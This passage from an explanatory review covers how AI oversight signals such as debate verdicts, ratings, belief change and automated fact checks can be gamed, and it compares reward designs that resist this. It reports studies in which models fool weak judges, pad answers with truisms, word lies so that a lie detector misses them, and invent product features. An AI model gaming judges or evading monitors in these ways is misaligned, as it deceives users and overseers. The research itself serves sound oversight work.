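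In a smaller project, proposed solutions became more accurate even as the critic fooled the judge. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with a much weaker Llama judge. One AI proposed a solution, the other criticised it, the proposer replied, and the critic had the last word. After about 50 steps of training, the judge began rejecting far more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it called the solution correct in its opening critique and then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

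The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway, probably because training compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded those that scored above the group's average. A judge that approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but correct solutions still score higher on average. Training goes wrong when wrong solutions score higher than correct ones, as happened with the plausible answers in the worked example.

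Wells and colleagues also trained a model on the judge's verdicts with no critic. Its accuracy rose too, though with a weak judge it rose less than it did with debate. Judge hacking therefore does not always prevent accuracy from improving, at least in a short run. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the single-player version. Kenton and colleagues say the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, and they consider their own harder problems a more realistic test.

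Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues report that fixed critics did no better than the single-player baseline in early trials, and conclude that Alice and Bob must learn together. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training without changing the model and got a different result. They generated up to 20 programs for each of 10 coding problems and kept the one that the judge rated highest. With no critic, this selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic as well brought only small gains that could be due to chance. However, long training can produce tricks that the model would almost never try at first, and selecting among 20 attempts can't. A fixed critic might therefore look adequate in this test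 but fail during long training.

### Would human judges resist better?

The judges in these debate-training experiments were AI models, so the results don't show how well people would judge debaters trained on their verdicts. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the quality of human judgement, although alignment training depends on it at every stage. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased and context-sensitive judgement, limited attention and limited expertise. The paper argues for a research programme and doesn't report an experiment.

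Advocates of debate accept that biased judgement is a serious problem. An honest opponent can expose a false claim, but this doesn't help if the judge reliably prefers the falsehood. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, calls systematic human error a weak point for debate and discusses changes to the protocol that could partly reduce the problem.

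Liu and colleagues measured how far rhetoric alone can move people who read both sides. They wrote AI debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias. Some versions added jargon, logical fallacies or an extra supporting reason, and others exploited people's tendency to stick with the first information they get. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit, with a bonus for being right. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 points (with a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. No technique had a statistically clear effect by itself.

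The researchers had first tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges, and kept it only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to rhetoric selected for its effect on AI judges. Training against an AI judge would also select for such rhetoric.

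## How can ratings, belief measures and fact checks be gamed?

Like verdicts, informativeness ratings, measures of belief change and accuracy checks on an AI's claims have errors that can be exploited, so each score can rise even when the judge gains nothing.

### Longer answers and more links

An informativeness rating measures how much judges feel they have learned. Learning can produce that feeling, but so can length, novelty and the appearance of good sourcing. Length had this effect on the annotators who compared written arguments, and novelty probably helped the conspiracy-promoting AI get higher ratings.

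The best large record of how sourcing affects users comes from Search Arena, a public website where people question AI systems that can search the web. Each user sees answers from two unnamed systems and votes for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Search Arena*) analysed 12,652 of these votes from seven weeks in spring 2025. They added differences between the two answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. For about 800 conversations, they also had an AI model open the cited pages and judge whether each supported the claim it was attached to.

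| Difference between the two answers | Coefficient | Odds of winning the vote, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | × 1.40 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | × 1.23 |
| Claims whose cited page supports them | 0.29 | × 1.34 |
| Claims whose cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 | × 1.31 |
| Claims whose cited page contradicts them | No clear effect | – |

Users gave almost as much credit for a link to an irrelevant page as for a link that supported the claim. Some of the irrelevant pages were close to the topic, so a user who only glanced at one could have mistaken it for support.

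These are correlations, and an answer with more links may be more thorough in other ways. Links also don't fully explain the votes, since models that reason at length before answering cited fewer sources than comparable models but generally won more votes.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effect of links. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own, and GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. Software then attached no links, one link or five. The links took some participants to pages from a web search on the answer, and others to pages picked at random from other people's questions. GPT-4 had already written the answer, so the links could not have improved it.

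Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Links raised trust even when they were random, though relevant links raised it more. Participants looked at the address behind a link in fewer than 10% of the answers with links. When they looked and the links were random, trust averaged 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without links. The participants who looked may already have been doubtful, so the lower average doesn't prove that looking reduced their trust.

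In Ding and colleagues' study, answers with five links earned no more trust than answers with one. This seems to conflict with Search Arena, where answers with more citations tended to get more votes. The results probably differ because Search Arena's users could compare the number of links in two answers side by side, while each of Ding and colleagues' participants saw the same number every time.

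Neither study asked people how much they had learned, so both are indirect evidence about informativeness ratings. The political persuasion experiments provide more direct evidence, since participants felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

#### Correcting votes for style

Operators of public model rankings now adjust votes for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method they introduced for the general chat ranking on the same website. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

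β_A − β_B + γ(L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B),

where the βs are the models' strengths, the Ls are the lengths of their answers, and γ is the effect of length, which the analysis estimates from all the votes. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

Suppose a model always writes answers twice as long as its rival's and wins 60% of the votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. The length term is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.33. If γ were 1, length would account for 0.33 of the 0.41, and we would expect the model to win only about 52% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

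When Li and colleagues applied the correction in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered much more than formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for length and formatting, and for how long an answer takes to load. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the original website has since corrected for two more biases in one group of votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation.

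The correction can also remove credit that an answer deserves. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. The method also covers only the features that someone has thought to measure, in settings where those features have the same effects. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena found in August 2025 that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. While it studied the difference, it made uncorrected scores the default for the search ranking, where irrelevant links had been earning votes.

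Recording what users do instead of what they prefer creates new loopholes. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents based partly on behaviour. One of its scores measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Models therefore had more chances to score if they made more mistakes, and earned nothing for getting things right the first time. In September, Arena changed the formula to count every turn it could judge.

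### Detail, confidence and arguing back

Belief change can be gamed because people also change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. It seems more reliable than a rating because the judge has to change their mind, not just approve of what the AI said.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, separately varied the detail and tone of an AI's replies. Each of their 304 participants judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions taken from ChangeMyView. Participants set a slider between 0 and 100, read an AI's reply and set the slider again. The slider could not rest at 50, so they had to take a side each time. Low-detail replies had one source and one key fact, while high-detail replies had at least two of each and at least two statistics. An AI model then rewrote the same content in a hedged tone ("might",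 "it is not clear") or a highly confident one ("undoubtedly"), or left it neutral.

| Tone of the reply | Average movement towards the AI's side | Switching sides, compared with a hedged reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | – |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | Odds about 2.1 times as high |
| Highly confident | 13.2 points | No clear difference |

More detail added about 3.7 points of movement and multiplied the odds of switching sides by about 2.4. High confidence did not significantly increase switching compared with hedging, but the comparison does not show that it reduced switching either. This result is weaker than Wu and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence "discourages" switching. The neutral tone worked best on both measures.

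People can reasonably shift their beliefs towards a more detailed reply, since sources and statistics are evidence. In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, and participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. Changes in tone gave participants no similar reason to shift, because the content stayed the same. An AI could drop an honest "might" from its answers and gain several points of belief change without adding any information. A score based on belief change therefore penalises a model for admitting uncertainty.

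The opinion half is closer to a test of pure persuasion, because the AI supported the participant's view in half the trials and opposed it in the other half, whatever the merits. People still moved towards the AI's side by 10.9 points on average.

People with weak initial beliefs moved much further than people with strong ones, so a system that can choose its listeners can raise its score by choosing people with weak beliefs. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also found that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions after repeated AI arguments. Those who trusted language models more, or were more agreeable, were easier to persuade.

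Belief measures also reflect misunderstandings. In almost 10% of Wu and colleagues' trials, participants misread which side the AI was on. This confusion accounted for some of the apparent resistance to the AI. Beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position in 19% of trials, but away from the position participants thought it had taken in only 12%.

Outside such controlled replies, useful and useless features usually appear together. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 gave practical help by recommending specific vegan brands and universities. It also agreed with people more often and used more long words, which may have made it sound authoritative. We can't tell from the total change in belief which of these features persuaded people.

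#### When the listener stops arguing

Listeners' beliefs about who is speaking can change the result even if the speaker behaves in the same way. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to persuade participants of the view opposite to their own.

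People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They may have felt that arguing was pointless. In pilot studies, participants thought an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they saw its position as programmed in. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so their original view was easier to change when they argued less.

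The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not reply to. Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

This mechanism may have contributed to the AI's lead over champion debaters, if participants guessed which partners were AIs. The version with limited speed and length seemed more human, and people may have argued back more against it, which would partly explain why it was less persuasive, though nobody has tested either idea.

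Encouraging judges to argue back is a possible defence, but a judge who rehearses reasons for a mistaken view will also resist an AI that is right. The better defence is the coin toss described earlier, which measures how far judges follow the speaker whichever side it argues. This works in an experiment, but an AI in ordinary use chooses its own side. The test also shows only that judges followed the speaker too readily, not what the speaker left out.

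### Leaving out the other half

As some of the conspiracy conversations showed, a speaker can mislead without saying anything false by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose a treatment has ten equally good studies. Four suggest that it works, each doubling the odds that it does, and six suggest that it doesn't, each halving those odds. A judge who starts at 50% and reads all ten ends with odds of 2⁴/2⁶, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. A judge who hears only about the four favourable studies, and treats them as a fair sample, ends with odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

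Every claim the second judge heard was true and came with a real source. The speaker would score 100% on a fact check, the judge's beliefs would change a lot, and the judge would probably rate the speech as informative.

In this example, a careful judge who knows that there are ten studies, and that the speaker would have mentioned any favourable one, could infer that the six missing studies are unfavourable and return to the answer of 20%. But judges rarely know how much evidence exists, and they often allow too little for what is missing, as in the experiments on legal arguments and disclosure games.

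To detect omission, an organiser needs to measure completeness as well as accuracy. One option is recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. The one-sided speech would score 100% for accuracy but only 40% for recall, since it mentions four studies out of ten. However, somebody has to list the relevant facts first. That is feasible for the studies of one treatment, but on a contested policy, people would disagree about the list for the same reasons they disagree about the policy. An opposing speaker can supply missing facts without a list, but only those they know.

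### Padding a fact check

A fact check doesn't depend on how the judge feels, so it seems harder to game. The usual automated method first has an AI model split a text into small, separate claims. A model then looks up each claim in a source such as Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is an automated estimate of claim accuracy:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose a biography makes ten claims and four are false, so it scores 60%. The writer then adds ten truisms, such as "she was a person" and "she lived in a place". Now 16 of 20 claims are true and the score is 80%. With 30 truisms, it would be 36 out of 40, or 90%. The reader has learned nothing more, and the four errors remain.

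Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model can learn this trick. They wrote a few sample biographies by hand, some full of obvious statements and others full of repetition, had a model generate more in the same styles, and trained two small models on the results. They then scored these models' output with FActScore, a popular measure of factual precision, before and after applying their own correction, CORE.

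| Biographies written by | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 is a much weaker model than Mistral 7B, but without the correction, its empty biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. GPT-2 did worse with repetition, scoring only 35%, probably because a model has to get at least one fact right before it can repeat it. Jiang and colleagues also falsified about half of the true claims in some biographies, then mixed in filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

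CORE filters claims after the text is split into them and before they are checked. The user, or a language model, first lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". Another model estimates the probability of each claim given those statements, and the claim gets a weight of −log *P*. A claim with a 99% probability weighs about 0.01 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 weighs about 10. CORE discards claims that follow from the obvious statements. From the rest, it selects the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, so a paraphrase cannot count twice, and sends only that set to the fact-checker. In the padded biography, CORE would remove the ten truisms and return the score to 60%.

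The weights also deal with the subtler trick of listing every possible answer. If a text says a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting the sentence gives one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. CORE keeps the combined claim, because it is more surprising than its parts, and scores it 0.

The correction can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, scored with a different version of factual precision, they fell from 83% to 71%, so corrected and uncorrected scores are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues concede that CORE doesn't guard against every kind of padding, and that it depends on the models that estimate probability and implication. An obscure but irrelevant fact would pass the test for surprise, so they allow an extra filter for relevance. Such padding takes more knowledge than stating truisms, but a model that can search the web could copy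 any amount of trivia.

Reporting the number of false claims next to the percentage is a simpler safeguard, because padding leaves the number at four. But the count alone would favour short answers that say little.

### What checking one claim at a time misses

Splitting a text into claims removes the connections between them. For example, a news report might say, "The mayor had lunch with the builder on Monday. On Friday the city awarded the builder a contract." Both sentences are true, but the report omits that the city had chosen the builder by sealed bid the week before. Most readers would wrongly conclude that the lunch led to the contract. The report still scores 100%, because that conclusion isn't on the list of claims. CORE would not help, since both sentences are distinct and informative.

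A checker could also write down what a typical reader would infer and check that. But readers differ in what they infer, so the checker would have to judge which inferences are typical. If participants misread an AI's stated position in almost one trial in ten, they will disagree more about what a text only implies.

Automated checkers also make mistakes about plain claims. Jiang and colleagues scored the same ordinary Mistral biographies with two methods. The one that looks claims up in Wikipedia gave 54.0%, while SAFE, which uses web search, gave 61.7%. SAFE also processes the claims differently, so the choice of source may not explain the whole gap, but changing the checker moved the score by nearly 8 points on identical text. For their own checks, they used a small model whose scores correlated at 0.95 with those of GPT-3.5, though the two models could agree because they make the same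 mistakes.

An automated fact checker's errors can be exploited even if they nearly cancel out on average. Suppose that 60% of a model's claims are true, and that the checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The measured score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, close to the true 60%. Now suppose the model's false claims become the kind that this checker accepts 80% of the time, perhaps because unreliable websites repeat them. The score rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86%, although 40% of the claims are still false. An organiser who validated the checker on the earlier text would not notice. People would have to recheck a fresh sample of accepted claims as the model changes, which is work the automated checker was meant to avoid.

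| Signal | What raises it without helping the judge | Main defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness rating | Length, invented novelties, links that nobody opens | Statistical correction for length and formatting | Features nobody has measured, and lost credit for useful length |
| Belief change | A more confident tone, undecided listeners, one-sided facts | Random assignment of sides, with beliefs recorded before and after | AIs that choose their own side, and what the speaker left out |
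| Fact check | Truisms, repetition, true statements that imply something false | Counting only distinct, informative claims | Omissions, false implications and the checker's own errors |

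## Which judge signal should an oversight protocol reward?

Every signal described so far can rise while the judge ends up further from the truth. A developer choosing between them can ask whether a signal needs ground truth, whether it tracks judge accuracy, and how much it rewards an AI that deceives the judge.

Oversight protocols need a judge because ground truth is scarce. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer who knew the right answer to every question could reward the AI directly for correct answers, without a judge.

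Judge accuracy is not enough by itself, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show with an example. Suppose an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right more than 90% of the time too. But the judge would pay just as much for a lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure the agent score difference,

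log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. It is zero if the judge believes truth and lies equally.

| Signal | Needs ground truth? | Tracks judge accuracy? | What a successful deception earns |
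|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness rating | No | Weakly | About as much as an honest answer, sometimes more |
| Belief change | No | Only if the AI argues for the truth | Full payment |
| Approval of a single answer | No | Until the AI finds the judge's systematic errors | Full payment |
| Debate win | No | Better, if the opponent can find the flaws | Full payment, but only if the opponent fails |
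| Improvement in the judge's scored accuracy | Yes | Yes, by definition | A loss |
| Tested understanding | Yes, for the test questions | Only for the facts tested | Nothing for a false fact on the test, full payment for a false impression built from true ones |
| Rating after the consequences | No, but it needs real or simulated outcomes | Where the outcome exposes the error | A low rating, once the error shows |

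Only scored accuracy does well on both of the last two tests, but it requires ground truth for every answer graded. The other proposals are meant to require less of it.

### What a false claim earns

Suppose an AI raises a judge's probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.8. If the protocol rewards belief change, the AI's reward is +0.3 whether the claim is true or false. The protocol could instead reward accuracy, measured by the reduction in the judge's Brier score. If the claim is true, the score falls from 0.25 to 0.04 and the reward is +0.21. If the claim is false, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.64 and the reward is −0.39.

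*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposes a similar reward for written text. A reader makes forecasts after reading the AI's text, and a proper scoring rule grades those forecasts against the correct answers. The AI therefore earns more reward by conveying its uncertainty along with the facts.

Developers also have to choose a scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of gpt-oss-120b with five different rules, keeping everything else the same. The rules graded the AI's own forecasts rather than a reader's. The model trained on the Brier score was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't, while the one trained on a logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

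### How many answers would someone have to check?

Suppose the developer can find the truth for only a share *c* of claims. The AI earns the Brier improvement on those and belief change on the rest. On average, pushing a false claim then earns

0.3(1 − *c*) − 0.39*c* = 0.3 − 0.69*c*.

This average is positive until *c* reaches about 43%. If the developer multiplies the penalties on checked claims by ten, the average for lying becomes 0.3 − 4.2*c*, which is positive only until *c* reaches about 7%.

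The calculation assumes that the AI earns zero for not pushing the claim, maximizes its average reward, and cannot tell which claims someone will check. It also assumes that the checks are always right. If one false claim in five passed the check, the 43% would rise to about 53%.

The zero is the least obvious of these assumptions. If the AI could argue for the true answer and move the judge just as far, it would earn 0.3 − 0.09*c*, which is more than the lie would earn if the developer checks any claims. But lies may be more persuasive, since the speaker can invent ideal evidence. If the lie moved the judge to 0.9 and the truth only to 0.8, the truth would earn a higher reward only if the developer checked more than about 11% of claims.

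Multiplying only the penalties can penalize an AI for conveying its uncertainty honestly. An AI that is 70% sure of a claim and moves the judge to exactly 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.04 on a checked claim. With tenfold penalties, its expected reward falls to −0.61. Multiplying the gains by ten as well keeps the rule proper on checked claims and leaves the 7% unchanged, though rare, large rewards make training noisier.

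A simpler solution is to stop rewarding persuasion on unchecked claims. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied how to get students to grade one another's essays carefully. In their scheme, a teaching assistant also grades a random sample. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a fixed reward on the rest. In the example above, a fixed reward for unchecked claims would make a false claim lose money on average at any checking rate above zero. The drawback is that an AI in training learns nothing from a fixed reward, so all its learning has to come from the checked claims.

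#### If the AI can learn what the checker misses

The assumption most likely to fail is that the AI cannot predict which lies will go undetected. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a case where it fails. Llama-3.1-8B was given situations in which it could lie, such as an executive asking about a recent failure recorded in the company's log. A detector that read the model's internal activity flagged probable lies. The intended reward was 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie.

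If the detector caught a random share *d* of lies, a lie would earn 2 − 3*d* on average, and honesty would earn more once *d* passed one-third. But under reinforcement learning, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies, because it had learned to word its lies so that the detector missed them. With a detector that caught 95%, 8% of answers were lies. Checking a random sample of answers is therefore much safer than using an automatic checker with the same average catch rate, because the model can't learn which lies random checks will miss.

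The training method also affected how often the model lied. When the model learned from a fixed set of paired answers, without trying out its own, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave also found that keeping the model close to an honest starting version helped reduce lying.

### Accuracy first, persuasion second

One position is that a protocol should reward persuasiveness only in accurate answers. An answer that contains a false claim would get no reward, however persuasive it is. The best support comes from the conspiracy experiments, where instructing the AI to be accurate weakened its promotion of false theories far more than its debunking of them.

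Without such a condition, dishonesty can go unpenalized. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents that carry out tasks and then report on them. A benchmark gives a failed task the same score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. The proposed system independently grades the work again and compares the result with the agent's report. It may give an agent the benefit of the doubt if the work failed only on formatting, unless it has confirmed that the agent lied.

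The same experiments showed that an accuracy condition doesn't stop an AI from misleading people with true statements. Supporters can reply that the AI misled people less than when it was free to invent evidence, and that a filter can be useful without catching everything. That is a good argument for using the filter, but not for rewarding an AI for being as persuasive as possible once it has passed.

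### A verdict, but only under opposition

Advocates of debate would keep the judge's verdict as the reward, but only after an equally capable opponent has attacked the answer. Kenton and colleagues think this is more likely to work on stronger models than alternatives such as regularly updating the reward model, because the model being trained also supplies the criticism. As it gets better at producing convincing errors, it should also get better at exposing them.

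Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared the incentives directly on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They calculated the score difference with Brier scores, so a perfect protocol would score 2 and one that rewarded truth and lies equally would score 0.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with the AI rewarded for agreeing | 1.24 |
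| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The one-sided argument is the closest to ordinary training on human feedback, and it gave the AI no more incentive to be honest than rewarding it for saying what the judge already thought. Debate's lead over both was small for an experiment with 100 questions. Consultancy did very badly, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute to the judge's back-and-forth with the consultant. But the consultant's instructions, unlike the debaters', said that its arguments did not have to be correct, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

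One objection to debate is that it rewards the opponent for winning, whether or not the opponent is right. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic learned to exploit the judge when there were no word limits, and Carro and colleagues still call preventing this an open challenge. Kenton and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, using known answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could learn this way, but slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy and stubborn. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every game worked less well as the supervised AI grew stronger.

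The reply is that a judge working alone is exposed to the same tricks and has nobody to point them out. This reply is persuasive when the opponent can find the flaw in an argument and the judge will check it. It is much weaker when the argument is too long or obscure for them to do so, and a developer may not know in advance which kind of argument a question will produce.

### Informing people and leaving the conclusion to them

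Another view is that a protocol should reward an AI only for what listeners learn, not for the position they end up holding. This suits questions such as the preschool motion, where the factual parts have right answers but the choice between priorities doesn't. It also protects listeners who have good reasons not to change their minds.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives this view some support. Human raters who received only search results and evidence from an AI were more accurate than raters with no help, so people could benefit without the AI telling them what to conclude. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy made no reliable difference to their accuracy, with or without AI help, and did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. Without AI help, accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one. A developer therefore probably can't make up for a poor AI reward by giving the judges better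 incentives.

Information is hard to reward because it is hard to measure. A protocol that rewards informativeness ratings would also reward made-up claims that seem new and links that nobody opens. A knowledge test is harder to game, but an AI could teach only the facts on the test, or only those that favour one side.

A developer could partly address this by writing the questions after the AI has spoken and drawing them from the best material on both sides. The AI would then have to prepare the listener to answer questions about facts that hurt its case. Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, so the method works best when people who disagree about the conclusion can agree on the questions.

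### Asking again after the consequences

Sometimes the judge's error becomes obvious later. For example, a shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice about a television but disappointed when the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating only after showing the judge what happened, which they call hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues argue that a shopper who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An AI can therefore raise its rating by making the shopper too optimistic. A rating based on the outcome removes this incentive. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers use a second AI model to simulate them. The simulation may contain mistakes, but as long as it does not depend on what the chatbot told the user, the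 chatbot gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations.

They tested the method in an imaginary online shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had a requirement, such as an 8K screen. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product that failed the requirement was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest one was worth 1.

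An AI model played the customer during training. When it rated conversations immediately, the chatbot's ratings climbed while the customers' real benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to exaggerate good features and, in one example, told a customer that two products had 8K screens when neither did. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings truthfully said that no option had an 8K screen.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

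| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were practically identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the second, even though the first left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The improvement in honesty also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up statements, the hindsight-trained model scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

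The shop was an easy case because the quality of the advice depended on one fact, which the customer learned at once. Many decisions have consequences that take years to appear or that nobody can trace to a single piece of advice. Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated situations will need other forms of simulation. Even in the shop, customers who bought nothing got no new information, so their second rating could not show that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

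Simulation could extend hindsight ratings to decisions whose results take longer to appear, but the judge would then depend on the simulator being right. On a disputed policy, a simulator built on the same mistaken theory as the AI's advice would show the judge the results that theory predicts. Hindsight ratings seem best suited to advice with quick, visible results, such as advice on a purchase, a repair or software.

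### When nobody has the answer

Some questions have no answer key and no outcome that will be known in time. Peer prediction can still score an answer to such a question by how it relates to answers from other people or models. Researchers originally developed the method to get honest reports from survey respondents and online workers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it for training language models. Several models answer a question. A small scoring model estimates the probability of model B's answer, first without seeing model A's answer and then after reading it. Model A earns

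log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability the scorer assigns to B's answer from 10% to 20%, A gains 1 bit. If it lowers the probability to 5%, A loses 1 bit. An honest and informed answer should help the scorer predict what others will say, including their mistakes, while an invented one should make its predictions worse. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, no model can raise its score by being dishonest while the others stay honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

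Researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer scores. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as the model it scored. Training on direct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well. Small scoring models could also identify the reading model that Wen and colleagues had trained on flawed rewards. That model had learned to mislead people without being told to.

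The method does not always reward honest or accurate answers. When Qiu and colleagues made two or three of four participants deceptive, one of their scoring models rewarded the deceivers. Average peer scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but fell with it in general knowledge (−0.56). Larger scoring models sometimes did worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the scorer, peer scores were negatively correlated with correctness, although a model of the same size did reasonably well as an ordinary judge.

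#### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give it. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 60% of respondents answer "true" and they had typically predicted 45%, each "true" answer scores log(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29. Respondents also score higher for accurate predictions.

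Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to make a small model less likely to change its answers to please a user. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 of the model's responses to a user who had stated an opinion, and treated those responses as the respondents. The training did not use the correct answers to the questions. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

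The score rewards the model for stating what it believes, whether or not that is true. Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that a group of responses that each state the opposite of the underlying belief would earn as much as an honest group. They expect training to keep responses honest because an ordinary chatbot starts out that way. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and Han, 2025) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. Several different models evaluate a generator's answers, and each earns rewards based on how informative its reports are about the others' reports.

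#### The case against learning from peers

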